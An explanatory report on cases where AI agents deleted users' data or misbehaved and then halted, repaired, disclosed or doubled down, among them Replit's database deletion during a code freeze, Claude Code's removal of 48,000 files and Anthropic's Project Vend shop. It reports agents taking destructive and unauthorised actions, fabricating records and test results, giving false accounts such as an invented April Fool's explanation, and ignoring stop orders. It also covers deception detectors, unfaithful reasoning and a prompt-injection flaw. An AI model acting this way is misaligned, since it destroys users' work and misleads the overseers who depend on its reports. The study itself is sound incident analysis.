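# When AI agents reverse a harmful or mistaken step and when they double down: the documented cases

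## What counts as reversing course or doubling down

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks over many steps. People use agents to write software, run online shops, test networks for security holes and tidy up files, often with little supervision. An agent may delete data that its user needed or attack a computer it had no permission to touch, and later in the same task its own text sometimes describes that step as a mistake. Some agents then stop, restore what they can and tell the user, while others carry on, explain the evidence away or give a false account of what they did.

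Press accounts tend not to distinguish between an agent admitting a mistake, stopping, and putting things right, so an agent that "confessed" seems to have done all three. Each claim needs its own evidence, and that evidence depends on how the agent works.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the core loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and of agents in general. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message. Many models also write reasoning text, called the chain of thought, before they act,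 which is also added to the prompt. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and tool results in one run is called a trajectory.

The model retains nothing between calls. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) points out that the software has to send the whole conversation again with each call, and in Codex each new prompt in the loop begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model therefore receives its earlier steps as text. If an agent has deleted the wrong folder and written "the old folder is gone", every later call includes that sentence, and the model produces text that follows on from it. The same record may also contain evidence that could prompt a correction, such as a later file listing that contradicts the sentence.

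Correction is less certain in long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. That list may omit the exact command that did the damage.

Bolin adds that much of an agent's output consists of changes on the user's machine rather than its closing message. A user who reads only the message will learn of a deletion only if the agent mentions it there.

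### Outcomes and triggers

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting out-of-date folders, starting with "Invoices-old". The agent instead deletes "Invoices", which holds the current year's accounts.

If the agent never checks its work, it ends by saying that Invoices-old is gone. That statement is false and the accounts are missing, but the agent made an honest mistake and never noticed it. Nothing in the trajectory shows that the step was wrong, so the agent never reaches a point where it could reverse course or double down.

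Suppose the agent then lists the directory to see how much space it freed. The listing shows Invoices-old but not Invoices, and the agent writes, "I removed the wrong folder." This is recognition, the point at which the agent writes that a step was, or may have been, harmful or mistaken. The definition is based on what the agent writes because outsiders can check it, and it implies nothing about whether the agent is aware of the mistake.

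A reversal is a change of course after the agent recognizes a harmful or mistaken step, and it has up to three parts. Halting means stopping the harmful course of action, even if the agent doesn't undo or report anything. Repair means undoing the damage or restoring the earlier state. Disclosure means telling the user or operator what the agent did, and it counts as prompted only if someone asked.

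An agent doubles down when it recognises a harmful or mistaken step, or is challenged about one, and then persists, rationalises or conceals. It persists when it carries on as before. It rationalises when it explains away the evidence of harm so that it can continue the task. It conceals when it hides a step or gives a false account of it, including by fabricating data or altering records.

| What the agent does after "I removed the wrong folder" | Halts | Repairs | Discloses | Outcome |
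|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops deleting and ends with "clean-up incomplete" | Yes | No | No | Halting alone |
| Restores Invoices from a backup and says only that the clean-up is finished | Yes | Yes | No | Silent repair |
| Tells the user about Invoices and stops, without looking for a backup | Yes | No | Yes | Confession without repair |
| Tells the user about Invoices and goes on deleting without checking names | No | No | Yes | Disclosure with persistence |
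| Stops, restores the folder and tells the user what happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full reversal |
| Goes on deleting without checking names and mentions nothing | No | No | No | Persistence |
| Writes that the files were "probably duplicates" and goes on | No | No | No | Rationalisation |
| Stops deleting, fills a new Invoices folder with made-up files and tells the user that nothing is missing | Yes | No | No | Concealment |

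Silent repair can look like the best outcome and still do harm. If an agent restores accounts from a week-old backup without telling the user, the user loses a week of accounts and has no reason to look for them. A single run can also have more than one outcome. An agent may rationalise its mistake for ten steps and confess at the eleventh, and a single verdict on the whole run would hide that change.

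An agent that hasn't recognized its mistake can still double down if someone challenges it. Suppose the agent never noticed that it had deleted the Invoices folder by mistake, and an hour later the user asks where the folder is. The agent may check and admit the deletion, which is prompted disclosure. Or it may answer, without checking, that no such folder ever existed. That counts as doubling down even though the agent's text never called the deletion a mistake, because the question gave it a reason to check. The term describes what the agent did and doesn't imply that it lied.

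A trigger is the event or condition that preceded a reversal or a doubling down. In the example, the directory listing and the user's question are both triggers. An instruction never to stop until the disk is half empty could be the trigger for doubling down. Calling something a trigger means only that it came before the behavior. Showing that it caused the behavior requires comparing runs with and without it.

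### Errors and lies

Suppose the user next asks whether a backup exists, and the agent wrongly answers that there is none. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) drops the intent requirement and requires only that the speaker believe the statement to be false. Under either definition, the agent's answer is a lie only if the agent believed a backup existed when it answered, so a wrong guess made without checking is an error.

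A false statement can have other innocent explanations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it may be a conditioned response, learned in training, to a certain kind of question, or part of a role the model is playing. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini held to the claim so firmly that they describe the result as a changed belief rather than deception.

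The trajectory contains some of the evidence that would separate these explanations, because it shows what information had reached the agent. If a listing that includes the backup appears twenty lines before the denial, ignorance is a poor explanation, though the model may have overlooked the line. The model may also state its intention in its chain of thought. For example, one of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide a belief wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing it, then told the user that it had no such information.

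Researchers can also rerun the scenario under different circumstances. Smith and colleagues draw a comparison with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, a learned habit is a better explanation than a plan to mislead. Researchers could similarly vary what the user already knows about the backup and see whether the agent's denial changes.

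*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a comparison of this sort using two rates. Its hallucination rate is 1 − P(truth), the share of false answers to a plain question. Its lying rate is 1 − P(truth | lying intent), the share of false answers when the prompt tells the model to mislead or gives it a reason to. The gap between the two rates measures the effect of such prompts over many answers, so it cannot show whether any single false answer is an error or a lie.

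Automatic lie detectors cannot do so reliably either. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four of them on 13 models that they had trained to deny things the models' own reasoning showed they believed. One, a language model that read the chain of thought, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The other three, which relied on the models' internal activations or output probabilities, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The 0.82 is partly an artefact, because the team had selected for beliefs that were readable in the chain of thought.

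Retellings of famous cases often leave out whether the agent had information that contradicted its claim. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, it claimed that rollback was impossible. Natangelo calls this "a deceptive response" because the rollback feature had existed for months. That shows the claim was false, but not that the agent had any information about the feature.

### Confessions and chains of thought

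When a user asks an agent why it did something, the question is added to the end of the context and the model generates new text in reply. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* informally demonstrates that this text can explain things that never happened. In a conversation with no history, the blogger told ChatGPT that it had recommended a giraffe as chief executive of a start-up. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had relied too heavily on "superficial traits". When the accusation was more believable, ChatGPT also apologised for advice on planting radishes that it had never given, and gave reasons for it.

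A few chats with one product are enough to show that a model can fluently confess to something it didn't do. An agent that has just deleted a folder can give a somewhat more reliable account, because the command is in its context, and anyone with the log can check what it says it did. Its explanation of why it did so is harder to trust. If the agent writes that it panicked, it may only be producing text that fits the user's accusation.

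Chatbots' self-reports can be informative, so AI Weirdness goes too far in concluding that self-reflection by chatbots is meaningless. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites introspection research with causal evidence linking models' self-reports to their internal states, and an experiment in which training models to admit factual mistakes also led them to admit hidden objectives. But none of this work shows that a particular deployed agent's account of a deletion is accurate. A confession on request still counts as prompted disclosure, since the user learns that the folder is gone, but it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the folder unless something written earlier supports the explanation.

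The chain of thought is better evidence because the model writes it before acting, when nobody has yet asked for an explanation, and because it is part of the input that produces the action. It is still fallible. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer, and they test this by interfering with it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several methods, including inserting a mistake into the reasoning and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the reasoning to reach it. Other experiments plant a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it, and that they often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on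 an answer. The two reviews disagree on whether larger models are more or less faithful.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model would probably have to do some planning in writing to fill a folder with convincing fake invoices, but a single delete command requires no planning.

A statement in a chain of thought is stronger evidence than an omission. Smith and colleagues consider a case generally unambiguous when the text states an intent to deceive, but omissions are much harder to interpret. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models left key factors out of their reasoning, and in which some model families were much easier to monitor through their reasoning than others. Training can also cause omissions. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point to an experiment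 by Baker and colleagues in which penalties for reasoning about cheating led models to hide it. An agent that notices its mistake but doesn't mention it may leave the same log as one that never noticed, so some cases that look like honest mistakes may be concealment.

### Kinds of record

Much of what the public knows about these episodes comes from users, who can usually show the damage and the agent's messages but seldom much more. Codex, for example, returns its reasoning to the user's machine as a short readable summary with an encrypted block attached. Users also choose which episodes to post and which screenshots to include. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw on news articles, and Ezell and colleagues find that these collections lack the logs, system details and tool information an investigator would need to identify a cause.

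The company that runs the model can hold complete logs, including the chain of thought, and can rerun the episode, so its post-mortem can establish the sequence of events far more precisely than a user's report can. But the company decides what to publish, and Ezell and colleagues judge that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Logs also expire. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it stored nothing by default.

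Independent investigators have less reason to protect the company, though they still depend on its data. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this dependence with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories did not establish whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be an unnoticed mistake, and the second would be close to persisting after recognizing the problem. Investigators would need logs and reasoning traces to determine which happened.

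Researchers can repeat an experiment many times, which they can't do with a real incident. In resampling, they run a model repeatedly from the same starting point to estimate how often it behaves in a given way. In a continuation test, they place a model partway through a trajectory that contains a bad step and record what it does next. They can also add or remove one trigger to find out whether it matters. The weakness of experiments is that the model may not treat the scenario as real. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether scenarios from *The MASK Benchmark* looked like prompts they would meet in actual use, and the larger, newer models generally rated most of them unrealistic. A model that takes a deleted folder to be part of a test may be more or less likely to admit the deletion than one working on someone's real accounts.

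## Coding agents that deleted users' data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, set out to build an app in 30 days with Replit's coding agent, which writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. He posted about the work on X almost daily, and on 18 July he wrote that the agent had deleted his company's entire database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing.

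Lemkin's posts support the claim that the agent deleted a company's data. They give much weaker support to the claims, which soon appeared in retellings, that it faked records to hide the loss and lied about whether the data could be recovered.

### The Replit case, day by day

Lemkin numbered the days of his experiment. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* places Day 4 on 13 July and Day 8 on 17 July, and the other dates can be counted from these. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) dates several of the same posts a day later, possibly because of a time zone difference.

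| Date | Day | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 4 | By now the agent is overwriting parts of the app on its own, generating fake reports and inventing people |
| 16 July | 7 | Lemkin calls Replit the most addictive app he has ever used; the agent admits to being "lazy and deceptive" |
| 17 July | 8 | Lemkin complains of fake data, fake reports and lies about a test; the agent deletes the database |
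| 18 July | 9 | Lemkin posts the agent's admission, then posts that a rollback has worked although the agent called it impossible |
| 20 July | 11 | Replit's chief executive replies; the agent breaks the code freeze again |

Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* is the source for the events of Day 4 and the admission on Day 7. Lemkin wrote in a "Day 9" post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, that the deletion had happened the day before. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* reports that he first suspected it a little over a day after his cheerful Day 7 post, when he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. His post about the successful rollback, reproduced by LatestLY, is also dated 18 July. Lemkin therefore believed for a day or so at most that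 his data was gone for good.

The only account of what triggered the deletion comes from the agent's replies to Lemkin. Fortune reports that the agent told him under questioning that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, and that it had run commands without the human approval his instructions required. Those commands wiped the production database, the live copy the app depended on, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. An explanation given on request is weak evidence of why an agent acted, so its claim that it panicked deserves little weight. Its claim about the empty queries is more useful because Replit could check it against its logs.

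Tom's Hardware reports that the agent admitted to destroying the production data "when pushed", and Lemkin then had it rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. The title of Athrappully (2025), *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, mentions a denial, but the agent admits the deletion at length in the screenshots that Lemkin posted.

Lemkin wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it". He may have been referring partly to a message in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, in which the agent tells him that the system worked when he last logged in, then mentions a problem with the database. The message counts as concealment if the agent still had its own delete command in its context, because it left out the cause. If the command had dropped out of the context, the agent was describing a problem it had just found. A screenshot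 of the message doesn't show whether the command was still there.

The apology had no visible effect on what the agent did next. According to The Register, Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit, and that the agent had violated the freeze again seconds after he posted. He then found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test, a check on one small piece of code, wouldn't delete a database.

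### Did the fake records cover up the deletion?

SFist (2025) reported in its headline that the agent panicked, deleted production data and then hallucinated a cover-up. Geeks Around Globe writes that the agent responded to the deletion by, among other things, creating 4,000 fake user records and false test results, and concludes that it "actively masked the problem".

Lemkin's dated posts suggest a different order, in which he was complaining of fabrications before he knew of any deletion. On 17 July he wrote that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day" and that it "kept covering up bugs and issues" with fake data, fake reports and lies about a unit test. Gil traces the first fakes to Day 4, when the agent was also writing fake entries into the company's real database and had built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app seem to work. Hackaday also reports that, before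 the database disappeared, Lemkin was fighting to stop the agent from generating synthetic data.

The order of events is partly uncertain. The deletion probably also happened on 17 July, so some of that day's false reports may have come a few hours after it. The most widely repeated fabrication, a database of 4,000 fictional people, is undated. Lemkin described it in a LinkedIn video, which The Register summarises without saying whether the fabrication came before or after the deletion. These may be the same invented people that Gil mentions on Day 4, or a later set.

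The agent had been fabricating for about four days when it deleted the database, so the deletion can't have triggered the fabrication. None of Lemkin's dated posts describes the agent faking anything to hide the missing data. The retellings combined two separate kinds of misconduct into one story, in which the agent fabricated to cover up the deletion.

The earlier fabrications may also have been concealment, if the agent had already acknowledged in its text the bugs that the fake data hid. Its "lazy and deceptive" admission on Day 7 suggests that it had, but agents readily agree with accusations. Some of the invented people may simply have been test data. Programmers routinely fill an unfinished app with made-up records to see whether it works, and an agent trained on their code may do the same without labelling the records as samples. The false reports of test results are harder to explain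 this way.

### Did the agent lie about the rollback?

Replit saves checkpoints of an app during development, and a rollback returns the app to one of them. The agent told Lemkin that rollbacks did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback against that advice, as Vanlightly puts it, and got his data back.

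The agent's claim was false. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's quick-start documentation, a rollback reverts "any database changes" along with code edits. But the documentation doesn't establish what the agent believed.

According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave the innocent explanation, writing that the agent had been working without "the proper internal docs", a problem Replit had begun to fix. He had a commercial reason to prefer this account, since it is easier to supply missing documents than to fix a dishonest product. But Replit is in a position to know what information it gives its agent. The explanation also fits how agents work, because a model can use facts about the product around it only if they were in its training data or are in its context.

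The claim also fits ignorance better than deceit, because it made a recoverable loss look permanent. A lie meant to hide damage would normally make the damage look smaller. An agent that knew about the rollback and wanted to escape blame could have restored the data.

Missing documents do not fully explain what the agent told Lemkin. Without the relevant page, it could have said it didn't know, or tried the rollback to find out. Instead it made a false claim about its own actions, saying it had destroyed all versions of the database. Most plausibly, it guessed confidently without checking, in a conversation that was already about total destruction. That would make the claim an error rather than a lie, though a careless one about what the user most needed to know. Only the agent's full context and reasoning could rule out a lie.

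Fortune reports that after the rollback succeeded, Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. He later told the magazine that all AIs "lie", and that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it. If he had accepted the claim and started again from an empty database, he would have abandoned records that Replit still held.

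### Replit's reply

In a public reply on 20 July, Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, calling this "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". Gil reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. The technical changes Fortune lists are an automatic separation between the development and live databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a planning-only mode in which customers can talk to the agent without it being able to change the code.

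Nearly all of these changes limit what an agent can damage. Only the access to internal documentation concerns what the agent tells a customer afterwards. Masad's reply is also the strongest evidence in the case that the deletion took place, because it comes from the party with the most to lose by admitting it, but he did not confirm the cover-up or the lie.

Reports differ on who recovered the data, but none credits the agent. Gil and Fortune credit Lemkin, while an article in Fast Company, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. The two versions could both be true if Lemkin used the rollback that Replit had built.

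### Gemini CLI and PocketOS

In the same month, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, lost files belonging to Anurag Gupta, a user. According to Gupta's analysis, he asked the agent to move the contents of one folder into a new one. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files to a folder that did not exist. In such a move, Windows gives each file the name of the missing folder, so each file overwrote the one before it.

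Before it did any harm, the agent could have listed the parent folder and seen that the new folder was missing. It noticed only afterwards, when Gupta complained that he could not find the folder and its own search for the files came up empty, contradicting what it had written earlier. It then told him in extravagant terms that it had failed him and lost his data. Unlike Replit's agent, it was right that it could not recover the data.

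In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. The article's title comes from the agent's confession, which, as in the Replit case, came only when someone asked for it.

An agent's confession that "I guessed instead of verifying" is more useful than "I panicked" because part of it can be checked. A log of the agent's commands would show whether it had looked up what it was about to delete. The confession also seems to imply that the agent considered checking and decided to guess, which the log could not show.

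How much data PocketOS recovered is harder to establish. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports an estimated loss of three months of data, but according to its headline, the agent also wiped all the backups. A company that lost only three months of records probably had an older copy somewhere, so "all backups" may mean only the backups that the agent could reach. The estimate also dates from early coverage and doesn't account for anything restored later. A firm figure would have to come from PocketOS, whose side of the story a man named Crane published, or from its cloud host, Railway.

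### "I broke something"

In the fourth case, a user whom the agent addressed as Craig was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. The user described the case in a Reddit post in September 2026 and has since deleted the post, but TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* quotes an archived copy.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the user told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh needed a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The existing script could not refresh the old mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

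The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look like any other but lead to a different place on the disk. These led back to Craig's live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent had written its script to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but that Windows treats junctions differently. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Subtracting the 7,332 files the agent was supposed to delete leaves 48,218 from the live project.

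Craig might have restored them with Git, a tool that stores a project's past versions, but the script had also reached the folder where Git keeps those versions. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 file paths, but the files' contents were gone. Craig acknowledged that he had no up-to-date copy on GitHub or a similar service.

The agent then wrote: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." It went on to describe the damage.

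The word "stop" was addressed to Craig and does not mean that the agent interrupted a deletion. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the script had already finished. The reports don't describe any repair, so the outcome counts here as disclosure alone.

The agent appears to have disclosed the error unprompted. Centrum.cz states that the agent noticed the error itself, and its message opens by asking for the user's attention, which suggests that nobody had requested it. The script's log may have alerted the agent. It listed more than seven times as many deletions as there were files in the mirror, an obvious clue if the agent read it.

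Agents normally finish a task with a message to the user, so Craig would have received one anyway. The agent could have reported the ten successful repairs and described the eleventh as incomplete, but it put the damage first. That makes this the clearest case of unprompted disclosure among the four, though the evidence is a single message.

Two other users have published similar messages. Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted nearly two decades of family photographs. According to Futurism, his screenshot begins, "I need to stop and be honest with you about something important." In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent that wrote "I need to be completely honest with you" before admitting that it had deleted an entire web app. Neither user shows the preceding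 exchange, so either agent may have been answering a question. On the forum, Saw_Moe received an apology, a promise that internal teams would investigate and a request to file a bug report.

### Speed and what remains to be reversed

The four agents differed in what they told their users, but none of them halted a deletion.

| Case | What the agent saw | When it recognised the error | Who raised it | Halted? | Repaired? | Disclosed? |
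|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Empty query results, by its own account | In reply to questions | Lemkin | No, and it later broke the freeze again | No, and it called a rollback impossible | Yes, prompted |
| Gemini CLI | A search that did not find the moved files | After the files had gone | Gupta, who could not find the new folder | No, the moves had finished | No | Yes, after Gupta's complaint |
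| PocketOS | Unknown | In reply to a question, as far as is known | The user | No, the deletion took nine seconds | Unknown | Yes, prompted |
| 48,000 files | Possibly the script's deletion count | After the script had finished | The agent | No, the script had finished | None reported | Yes, apparently unprompted |

It would be unfair to blame the agents for not halting. Craig's script deleted about 540 files a second, so thousands were gone before anyone could have read the first lines of its log. The agent had even less chance to react, because a model normally receives a command's output only after the command has finished. If a single command deletes everything, the agent cannot halt partway, whether the command takes nine seconds or an hour.

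A slow command gives the user a chance to stop it. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, such as Guillemot's home directory. The script identified them correctly, but the agent had used the same variable name for the test target and for the clean-up after the test, so the clean-up deleted the home directory. Guillemot noticed and stopped the process himself, but lost a week's work.

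Even when there is more time to stop a destructive action, the agent or user may not use it. The command that destroyed Saw_Moe's project had been running for over 16 minutes when the agent admitted what it had done. When an agent does damage in many small steps, the model can stop before each one. TechRadar mentions a February 2026 case of this kind, in which an agent called OpenClaw kept deleting and archiving hundreds of emails after its user, the Meta researcher Summer Yue, told it to stop.

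Even a willing agent can do little to repair a deletion unless the user or the vendor has already made a copy that the command did not reach. Lemkin had one because Replit kept checkpoints. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, a package manager and the logs of his own sessions. Craig's only history was in the folder that the script was emptying. Tom's Guide concludes from the PocketOS case that at least one copy should be offline, because an agent with the credentials to a cloud account can delete the backups in that account too.

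An agent that has deleted data can still tell the user, and how soon and how accurately it does so affects the chance of recovery. Commenters advised Craig to try file-recovery software or Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps earlier versions of files, so the loss may not have been final, although TechRadar describes it that way. Recovery software works best when nothing has written to the disk since the deletion, so the agent's immediate "stop and read this" had some practical value even though the files were gone. Replit's agent also admitted its deletion, but its false statement about the rollback could have discouraged Lemkin from trying it, and the rollback was the only step that worked.

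### What a user's report can show

A user's screenshot is decent evidence of what an agent wrote. If it includes the user's previous message, it can also show whether the disclosure was prompted. Lemkin's posts show this well, and because he published them as events unfolded, their dates are enough to correct the story about the fake records.

Evidence for the damage varies. Masad confirmed Replit's deletion, but Antipov notes that no one has independently confirmed the loss of the 48,000 files, and the post's evidence was a photograph of a screen. The post is somewhat more credible because Craig blamed himself for having no proper backup. Someone inventing the story would have had little reason to include that admission, which drew a good deal of mockery among more than 1,400 replies.

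Users seldom publish the full trajectory. It would show whether Lemkin's agent had any text about rollbacks in its context, whether PocketOS's agent checked anything before it deleted the database, and what Craig's agent read just before it wrote to him. Users may be able to get some of this material. Guillemot had session logs complete enough to help him rebuild his lost files, and such logs would also show the commands an agent ran, their order, and the output it received.

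## Shopkeeping agents observed over weeks

An agent that runs a shop does the same job for weeks and gets similar requests from the same customers, so observers can check whether it sticks to a correction. Users who report a deletion seldom describe how the agent behaved in the following weeks. Lemkin's posts are a partial exception, since they show Replit's agent breaking the code freeze again within days of admitting an earlier violation.

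The fullest records come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real and simulated small businesses.

### How Project Vend worked

In 2025 the two companies put Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius. It describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The conference organiser AI Engineer calls this first phase a month-long trial. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces some of the agent's standing instructions, under which it owned a vending machine, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

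Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and use an email tool to contact wholesalers or ask for physical help, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its employees restocked the shelves. Claudius also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Once a decision had dropped out of its context, Claudius could act on it only if it had written the decision down and looked it up.

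Many people could correct Claudius. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could question it on Slack at any time, and Andon Labs handled every physical step. But the customers also began trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

### Discounts that came back

Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, a novelty that had become a craze in the office.

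One employee then questioned why Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes. Anthropic reports that Claudius was offering them again within days.

The halt to discounts was temporary, so an observer who stopped watching on the day of the announcement would have recorded only that Claudius accepted criticism and changed its policy. Anthropic's account doesn't include the notes and messages that would show why the discounts resumed. Claudius may have lost track of the plan, since Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase. Or it may have had the plan in its context and still given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic speculates that training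 as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant requests, including those for discounts. If so, the same willingness led Claudius to agree first with the employee who criticised the discounts and then with the customers who wanted them.

Claudius sometimes persisted despite criticism. When a customer pointed out that it was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, it did not change the price.

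### An invented colleague and a false explanation

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, which had no such employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its contract with Andon Labs. From then on it wrote as though it were a human.

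The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. According to Anthropic, Claudius "became alarmed by the identity confusion" and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It wrote in its internal notes that it had met with Anthropic security and learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

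The explanation was false, because the meeting never took place and no part of the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered, but it mentions that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For instance, Claudius had been told it was communicating by email and had discovered it was using Slack.

The false story could have helped Claudius recover by reconciling its claims to be human with the employees' objections, both of which were probably in its context by morning. Once the context included a note saying that somebody had tampered with it, Claudius could treat the human identity as a finished prank. This would explain the order of events, but nobody reran the episode without the note. Claudius may have recovered for another reason, such as the overnight messages dropping out of its context.

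Claudius halted, but it gave the employees a false account of what had gone wrong. That meets the definition of concealment, although Claudius may not have been lying. If it wrote the fictional meeting into its notes and later read them back, it may only have been repeating its records. Either way, an operator who believed the story would have looked for a prankster and left the fault in place, though Anthropic could easily check whether its own security team had held a meeting.

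### Corrections in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the experiment's second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the original model and the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius gained a web browser, a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It still had no way to make payments, so a human had to approve every purchase. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's manager, set sales targets and approved or denied its financial requests.

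The clearest correction in phase two concerned an onion contract. An engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions in January at the market price, and the two sides would settle the difference from the agreed price. Another employee told the agents that this would break the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan, apologised for "the initial overreach" and said it would stick to legal bulk buying.

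The agents changed the plan because a person gave them a specific fact. Neither agent had raised the legal question, although Seymour Cash had researched suppliers. The correction was also easy because nobody had yet bought or promised anything. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone proposed a similar contract later, so readers can't tell whether the correction lasted.

Claudius dropped another plan without acknowledging that it had already begun to act on it. After an employee reported seeing people take items without paying, Claudius asked that employee to act as its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off, replying, "This would need CEO approval anyway…".

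In a third episode, Claudius did not correct itself. During a vote on a name for the new manager, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the post back to Seymour Cash.

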